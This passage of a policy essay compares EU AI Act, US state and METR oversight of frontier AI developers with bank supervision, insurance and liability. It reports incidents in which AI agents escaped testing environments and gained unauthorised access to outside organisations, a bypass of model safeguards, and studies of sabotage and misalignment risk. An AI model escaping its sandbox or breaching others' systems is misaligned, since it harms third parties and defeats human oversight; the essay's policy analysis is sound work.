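- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
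- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

The article doesn't define how much risk is too much, and the Basel Committee's four principles leave a similar gap. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its obligations.

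Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and reviews it at least once a year. The developer itself chooses and justifies the levels of risk it will accept, much as a bank's board does.

The developer also prepares a model report for each new model, which the AI Office should normally receive by the time the model goes on the market. The report covers the tests and safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also describes conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, which is a little like a bank's reverse stress test. The developer updates the report if something undermines the reasoning, and generally every six months for its most capable models. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model's release.

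The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left Article 55 unchanged but weakened the code's formal status. The Commission can no longer approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. According to the amending law, codes also have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a developer complies. A developer can still use the code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission may disagree.

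Banks often treated the ECB's non-binding ICAAP guides as rules and copied phrases from them, and AI developers could easily do the same with the code. Technology companies already complain that the law diverts money from engineers to lawyers who handle the paperwork, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). That complaint is weaker for the largest developers, several of which published safety frameworks before any law required them to.

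### What the AI Office can demand

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The imaginary developer, whose model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks, might report that the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office might suspect that the tests were too easy.

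The AI Office can begin with an informal "structured dialogue". It can then formally request documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can ask for access to the model and its source code. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if it has no doubts about the developer's paperwork.

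If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to add safeguards. It can also restrict the model's availability, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. If the developer offers during the dialogue to add safeguards, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

Article 93, which contains these powers, lets the Commission require a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It doesn't mention Article 55, which covers severe risks. On a literal reading, the Commission therefore has to complete an evaluation before it can demand better safeguards, whereas an ECB team can demand better stress tests from a bank just from reading its ICAAP and finding them weak. The omission may be a drafting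 mistake, and the Commission can partly get round it by threatening a fine.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum is €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 30% of turnover, for one with a turnover of €50 million. The same limit applies to a developer that withholds information or refuses access to its model.

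The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. These powers apply mainly where the same company makes both the model and the system, as with a developer's own chatbot. Officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. They can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. For the developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to about €2.7 million a day, far more than the daily amount the ECB charged Crédit Agricole for its late climate assessment.

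These powers resemble a bank supervisor's, but they enforce the rules for AI systems, whereas Article 55 applies to models. The AI Office could therefore inspect a developer's European premises to investigate how its chatbot works, but it has no express power to inspect them to investigate the model's systemic risks. Such a power would also have limited reach, because the leading American developers do much of their research outside the EU.

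### The two reviews step by step

The table compares the AI Office's powers over models with the ECB's yearly review (SREP).

| Step | ECB and a large bank | AI Office and a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | The bank | The developer |
| Who receives it | The bank's supervisory team, every March | The AI Office, around each model's release and after updates |
| What starts a review | The calendar, since the ECB examines every bank each year | The AI Office's own decision, for instance after an incident, a complaint or an expert alert |
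| Score | From 1 to 4, for each of four elements and overall | None |
| Demands short of a fine | Repairs with deadlines, more capital, limits on business or dividends | Information, access to the model, safeguards, binding commitments, restriction or recall |
| What is public | Banks' P2Rs and average results, but not the assessments or most scores | A list of models with systemic risk, and summaries of frameworks and model reports where the code requires them |
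| How the firm can object | It comments on the draft, and can then go to a review panel or the General Court | It comments on preliminary findings before a fine, and can then go to court |

The AI Act has no equivalent of the ECB's regular decision on each bank. The AI Office may monitor developers, but it isn't legally required to examine each one at set intervals or give them a written conclusion. A developer that submits a model report and hears nothing can't tell whether officials were satisfied with it or never read it. Northern Rock's supervisors chose to review the bank less often and missed a good deal as a result. The AI Office could adopt a yearly review cycle without a new law, using the framework reviews and model reports that developers already produce. It would mostly need enough competent staff. The 2026 amendments require it to have adequate resources, subject to the EU's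 budget process.

Scores would be easy to add, though less useful than in banking because there are few developers to compare. They could still show whether a developer was improving from year to year. Officials would also have to state a view on developers that had not caused any trouble.

The capital add-on would be harder to reproduce. A supervisor can set a P2R of 1.9% without accusing the bank of wrongdoing, and can lower it when the risk falls. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer only if it finds intent or negligence. It can require safeguards without finding fault, but only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. If a developer's risk assessment is merely mediocre, the AI Office can do little except try to persuade the developer to improve it.

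The ECB also grades its findings and gives banks deadlines to address them. The Commission can make a developer's commitments binding, but the AI Act sets out no similar routine for following up on smaller weaknesses.

The AI Act does better than Pillar 2 at letting outsiders argue that officials have been too lenient, which is hard to do in banking. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer.

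On appeal, EU judges can't set a bank's capital requirement themselves, but they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act. A developer that appeals therefore risks a larger fine.

### The first requests for information

The Commission made its first reported use of these powers by early September 2026. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it demanded information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. That is a reasonable way to save effort, but outsiders can't tell whether those developers had given satisfactory answers or had only met with the Commission more often.

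In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

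According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security (including whether developers run models in environments the models can't escape), outside evaluation, and monitoring of how people use models.

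As under Pillar 2, officials read the companies' own account, found it inadequate and asked for more. But a bank supervisor would have asked such questions every year, whereas the AI Office seems to have acted in these two cases because agents had already broken into other organisations' systems.

Regulators can rely on incidents only if they hear about them. The scientific panel's experts warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported and that leading developers have inadequate security and safety practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. If the experts are right, the AI Office needs routine reviews as well, because a developer with poor monitoring might report few incidents.

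On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

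It also has to consider how the United States will react. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that the American government might treat enforcement as an attack on its companies, as it had when the EU enforced its rules on digital markets. The ECB mostly supervises banks from its member countries, so it faces less of this pressure.

### Whether the law covers testing

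Both incidents happened during testing, and Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing. He thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that an escape could hardly count as putting the agent into service.

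The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the law during the testing phase, but could if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny notes that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the incident affected customers in the EU. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could also be treated as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

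The Act's text partly supports both sides. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, which would be odd if the Act did not cover that stage. But Scannell could answer that this duty begins when the model reaches the market, and that the developer must then look back at how it built the model. The exemption does not mention a test's effects outside the laboratory. It excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose to gather data, and breaking into Hugging Face was presumably not the intended purpose.

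Whether the exemption applies may depend largely on what the companies were doing with the models at the time. Apollo Research argues that the Act can apply once a developer deploys an AI system internally, or once people in the EU use its output, even if the developer never sells it. On that reading, only work that comes before any deployment is exempt. The exemption would be much harder to rely on if the agents were running on a model that the company had already released or deployed internally. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. That fits poorly with the argument that the Act didn't apply, though a company might notify the authorities just to be safe.

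Virkkunen maintains that the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). If the courts side with Scannell, Virkkunen will have been wrong about the incidents that raised the question.

Bank supervisors don't have this problem, because their powers cover the whole bank. The FSA chose to leave RBS's purchase of ABN AMRO out of its review, whereas the AI Office may have no power to examine the equivalent stage of a developer's work.

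### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but no official has to judge whether it is good enough. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less. A bank has less to gain from setting itself an easy standard, because its supervisor can reject it.

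New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law puts the new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks, so the office could borrow staff and practices from bank supervision. However, it won't have an equivalent of the capital add-on, and a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue.

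Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in a state law. The annual audit is closer to Pillar 2 in its timing, since someone will examine the developer even if nothing has gone wrong. But an auditor can only report its findings, and a state official still has to act on them. How much the audit achieves will also depend on whether the auditor tests the safeguards or mainly confirms that the documents exist. PwC's reassuring review of HBOS in 2004 is a good reason to insist on testing.

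## What outside reviewers have found in AI developers' own risk documents

Governments have barely begun to review AI developers' risk documents, but researchers and nonprofits have been reviewing them for some time. Their findings can help show whether these documents are boilerplate or biased, as supervisors found many banks' assessments to be, and whether they affect what a developer does. A safety framework mostly contains promises about future models, while in a risk report the developer states how much risk it believes its current models pose and why.

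### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

| Part of the framework | What it should contain | Median score | Score for matching the best developer on every criterion |
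|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis | A limit on acceptable risk, with measurable warning signs | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards chosen in advance, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
| Whole framework | | 18% | 54% |

A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers fell well short of what their competitors already did. The low scores also partly reflect a demanding standard, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have had decades to develop their methods. Most developers scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without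 saying how to measure them.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, a panel of experts graded nine companies on their safety frameworks and on broader matters such as current harms, governance and disclosure. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades for safety frameworks alone ranged from B- to F. No company scored above a D+ on "existential safety", which concerns the most extreme risks.

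### How a framework can score well and bind little

Suppose the imaginary developer promises not to release a model that completes half of its hacking tasks until outside testers have tried and failed to break the safeguards. This deserves a better grade than a promise to "consider" a pause, because an outsider could check whether the developer kept it. But a grade for clear wording does not measure how hard the promise is to change, and the developer can rewrite it in the week its model reaches 50%.

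Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked only whether commitments were present, and that a company may not follow the commitments it documents. The ECB's 2020 study of banks' internal assessments had the same limitation. A developer can also earn marks for documented governance while leaving the hardest decisions open. Most of the twelve used phrases such as "as appropriate" when describing major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who had final authority.

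Several developers measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models. If four developers have equally dangerous models, each can truthfully report that its own adds little to the existing danger. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards fall across the industry. They think the frameworks currently work better for helping a company improve than for letting outsiders hold it to account.

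### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic removed the most important promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, about two months after that study ranked the company first. The original policy, from September 2023, specified the safeguards Anthropic would need at each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

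Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It had also hoped for an industry consensus on the risks, but none had emerged. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who called the new policy more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

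Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, and the Basel Committee adopted a common minimum partly because differences between national rules distorted competition. But developers had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to pause is most valuable when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its promise at such a time. A bank, by contrast, cannot cancel its Pillar 2 requirement because a rival has a lower one.

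Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Stelling and colleagues had already complained that some developers weakened their frameworks without publishing a list of changes or a reason. Anthropic did better on this point, since it explained the February change and publishes marked-up copies of its revisions. It lists three more versions of the policy by the end of May, so anyone relying on the policy has to keep checking it.

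Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has a section on risk reports and their external review. The company thus loosened its commitments but agreed to disclose more, and outside reviewers have since learned a good deal from those disclosures.

### METR's reviews of the risk reports

METR had started reviewing Anthropic's reports before the policy changed. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own.

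METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that the section on automated research and development, which covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can control it, did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it replaced researchers.

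A bank supervisor would recognise this kind of criticism. METR said that the evidence did not show the risk was low, without claiming that it was high. METR was also more critical of the report than the FSA had been of HBOS's first ICAAP.

These reviews depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication, but it did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

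### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's next project was much closer to a supervisory inspection. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to test the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

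Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. One piece of evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. METR's main estimate was that the index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its progress.

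METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with substantial uncertainty. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how this could be consistent with a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms might have to improve up to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving algorithms requires both researchers' labour and computer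 time for experiments. If the two matter equally and computer time stays fixed, tripling the rate of improvement takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Sustaining that rate takes still more, because the easiest ideas run out.

This is a useful way to check a company's survey against its benchmarks, much as a bank supervisor compares an ICAAP with an outside estimate. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and different assumptions would give a different answer.

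### A factor of 1.97

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic reaches it if the company observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase, and progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues. It also reaches the threshold if a model could replace all of the company's researchers.

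The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR also read the private version, in which one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97 and Anthropic wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

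This is probably the clearest evidence of bias in an AI developer's risk report. The public statement was literally true, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold, which made the company look safer. But this is only one example, and Anthropic believed its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. It also gave METR the document that revealed the discrepancy. The estimate is so uncertain that the difference between 1.97 and 2 means little, as does the second decimal place of a P2R.

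Readers have to trust METR's judgement on most of this, because they cannot check it themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This may well be true, since details of how a company doubled its pace would be valuable to competitors. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

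### The threshold in a securities filing

Anthropic next addressed the subject in its share prospectus. In the first version, filed on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it said that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. The next day Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

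METR published its findings between the second and third versions, but the timing does not prove that they caused the change. American companies can be liable to investors for misleading statements in a prospectus, which may also have encouraged candour. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's website. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

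Letting a threshold depend on forecasts is sensible, because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research is done. But it also makes the decision harder to review, because the redactions covered forecasts for future models. The steps Anthropic's policy plans for this point include recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, but Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". By contrast, when a bank's capital falls into its buffers, the law automatically limits its dividends.

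### What legal powers would have added

| Stage | What METR could do | What a reviewer with a bank supervisor's powers could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Ask, and accept a refusal | Demand documents and test the unreleased models |
| August report | Publish its disagreement | Order a corrected version by a set date |
| Confidential data | Say that Anthropic had redacted it | Keep it confidential and compare it with other developers' data |
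| Threshold | Give an opinion on whether Anthropic had crossed it | Require a decision, with reasons and dated plans for safeguards |

The comparison with other developers may be the most valuable addition. METR could not determine why its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included all developers' models. A regulator with internal data from several companies might have been able to explain the drop.

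On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, requested the unredacted report. Anthropic refused on 4 December, conceding that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish, but bank supervisors routinely handle confidential information. In the United States, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

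Legal powers would not have guaranteed a better result. The FSA had the £7.1 billion figure for RBS and the authority to impose it, but set a lower requirement.

### A safety case for an aircraft

Safety cases have a longer history in aviation, offshore oil and other dangerous industries, and some have failed badly. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. They left many hazards open or unclassified, and missed the design flaws that probably caused the fire. An independent adviser endorsed the work without checking it properly.

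Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes a related argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so she wants analysts to look for ways it could be dangerous. METR's objections to the February risk report fit this warning, because the report relied too heavily on a small staff survey. An AI developer also has less excuse than the Nimrod's engineers for relying on a good record, since its newest model has hardly any record.

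Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases". Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages, which makes an important admission easier to miss. A long report can still be useful if it contains real information. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he had doubted the value of such reports but changed his mind after reading this one, because it disclosed problems that Anthropic could have withheld.

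### Whether the documents changed anything

One of those problems was an eleven-month gap, previously unnoticed by Anthropic, in the classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous material. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the gap led Anthropic to revise its assessment of some chemical and biological risks. Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". A document written purely for show would probably not have contained either change. It is less clear whether writing the report uncovered the gap or only made Anthropic disclose it.

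Outside review has also changed the documents. METR reviewed Anthropic's 11 February 2026 version of a sabotage report, received a revised version on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match (METR (2026)). Banks' capital adequacy statements similarly improved without clearly changing how banks lent.

Claude Mythos is the best example of an assessment affecting a release. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the model to selected organisations because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. This was an expensive decision for a company that sells access to its models, which suggests that test results can influence a launch. But managers worried about hacking might have done the same without a written framework or an outside reviewer, so the case does not show that either made the difference.

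Two months later, Anthropic shut down access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had just released, after the American government imposed export controls on them. Masnick, who writes for the blog Techdirt, reports that the government acted because someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. The government learned of this from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors.

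## What could take the place of a capital add-on for an AI developer

A bank supervisor who distrusts an ICAAP can raise the bank's P2R. If the imaginary bank's supervisor raises it by one percentage point, the bank needs €40 million more capital. The increase does four useful things:

- It absorbs up to €40 million of further losses.
- It makes risk costly. If shareholders expect a return eight percentage points above what the bank pays its lenders, the increase costs about €3.2 million a year.
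- It can match the supervisor's level of concern, since the supervisor could have chosen a tenth of a point or two points.
- It requires no proof that the bank has broken a rule.

A mistaken add-on also does fairly little harm. If the supervisor's suspicion turns out to be wrong, the bank has lost a few million euros and perhaps some lending, and the supervisor can lower the add-on the following year. Neither the AI Act nor the American state laws contain a measure with all these advantages.

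### Cash, share prices and losses nobody could pay

The largest AI developers look well able to absorb losses. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. A developer funded mostly by shareholders has a much higher capital ratio than any bank, so a minimum copied from Pillar 1 would probably not affect it.

But Anthropic plans to spend that cash and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, about six times what it held. No regulator requires it to keep any of the money for victims, and the balance does not grow when a test result looks worrying.

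A high share price would help victims even less, because it reflects expected profits, which a catastrophe would reduce just when the developer needed to sell new shares. It gives shareholders and managers something to lose, but the stock market may also reward faster development. AI-related shares fell worldwide in September 2026 after leaders of some of the largest developers called for slowing down, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

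Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not pay the damages it might owe. Suppose the imaginary developer could pay at most $50 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $500 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the developer would pay only $500 million of that on average. A safeguard that halved the risk would save society an average of $2.5 billion a year and the developer $250 million. If the safeguard cost $1 billion a year, the developer would lose money by adopting it, even though the benefit to society would exceed the cost.

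These amounts are plausible. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. No fund could compensate anyone for human extinction, which is among the "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" that Anthropic warns of in its prospectus (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

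In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) doubts that developers' inability to pay for the harm they cause is the main problem. Developers are racing for a huge market, and their leaders think the winner may shape humanity's future. Trout suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. That seems right, especially since a rich developer could keep the cash in government bonds and earn interest. Applying a bank-style capital requirement directly to AI developers would therefore achieve little.

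### Insurance, catastrophe bonds and shared liability

Compulsory insurance would make an AI developer pay each year for the risk of an unlikely disaster. The insurer could inspect the developer, insist on safeguards and charge more for riskier conduct. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that even crude premiums would help, because they would rise as a developer deployed its models more widely. Insurers have priced rare disasters reasonably well before. In the 1970s they estimated the rate of serious nuclear incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which was roughly right, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. Trout now works for a company that insures AI, but did the research before joining it.

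The insurance market is currently far too small for this. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks (CSIS, 2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic also warns that there may be no single insurer able to cover a catastrophic incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Trout estimates that a company can buy at most around $20 billion of cover commercially.

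Insurers normally rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent, but a flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of businesses at once. Insurers also cannot easily see how a customer uses AI, and they have struggled with a similar problem in cyber insurance. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover more than on making their customers secure.

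Trout's solution is a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together, which could inspect all of them and pay for shared safety research. An insurance mandate would have to rule out "captives", subsidiaries that insure only their own parent. CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition", because the money never leaves the group. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests a cheaper first step. The American government already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and it could make them price severe AI risks too. Regulators could then compare the insurers' estimates with the developers' own, though pricing the risks would not insure anyone against them.

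Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from other investors, who put it into a separate legal entity that holds it in safe assets. The developer pays these investors interest each year. If a defined disaster happens, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose it. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI, with an independent safety index that would raise or lower each developer's interest rate.

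The proposal assumes that the expected loss is 2% a year and that investors would want another 8% to 12%, four to six times the expected loss, because the risk is so uncertain. The yearly cost would then be 10% to 14% of the money invested. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but $5 billion is only 4% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

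The incentive would also be weak. A developer responsible for one fifth of a $500 million fund would have a $100 million share. If a bad safety rating raised its rate from 10% to 14%, it would pay another $4 million a year, which is 0.02% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion.

The disaster that would trigger a payout is also hard to define. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying out after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources, is faster, but the event may not correspond to real harm. Investors may also hesitate because an AI catastrophe would probably lower the value of their technology shares at the same time. The closest existing product, the cyber catastrophe bond, has a thin market. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) reports that no one had issued a bond of the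 usual kind in 2026 by early September, and attributes this to wider conditions in the insurance market.

If one developer caused more damage than it could pay for, Friedman would make the other developers pay the rest. Each would owe a share in proportion to its riskiness, which regulators might estimate from computing power, model size and AI revenue. Suppose the imaginary developer causes $200 billion of damage and can pay $50 billion. If its three rivals have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, they owe $75 billion, $45 billion and $30 billion of the remaining $150 billion.

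This would raise far more money than insurance can, and it would give developers a reason to watch each other and share safety techniques. Friedman would normally make the responsible company pay all it can first, so that it could not count on its rivals to rescue it. But rivals may know less about a developer than outside evaluators do, and a $75 billion bill could bankrupt one of them. The formula also reflects a developer's size more than how careful it is. A developer with poor safeguards would pay for its high risk rating only when another developer had a disaster.

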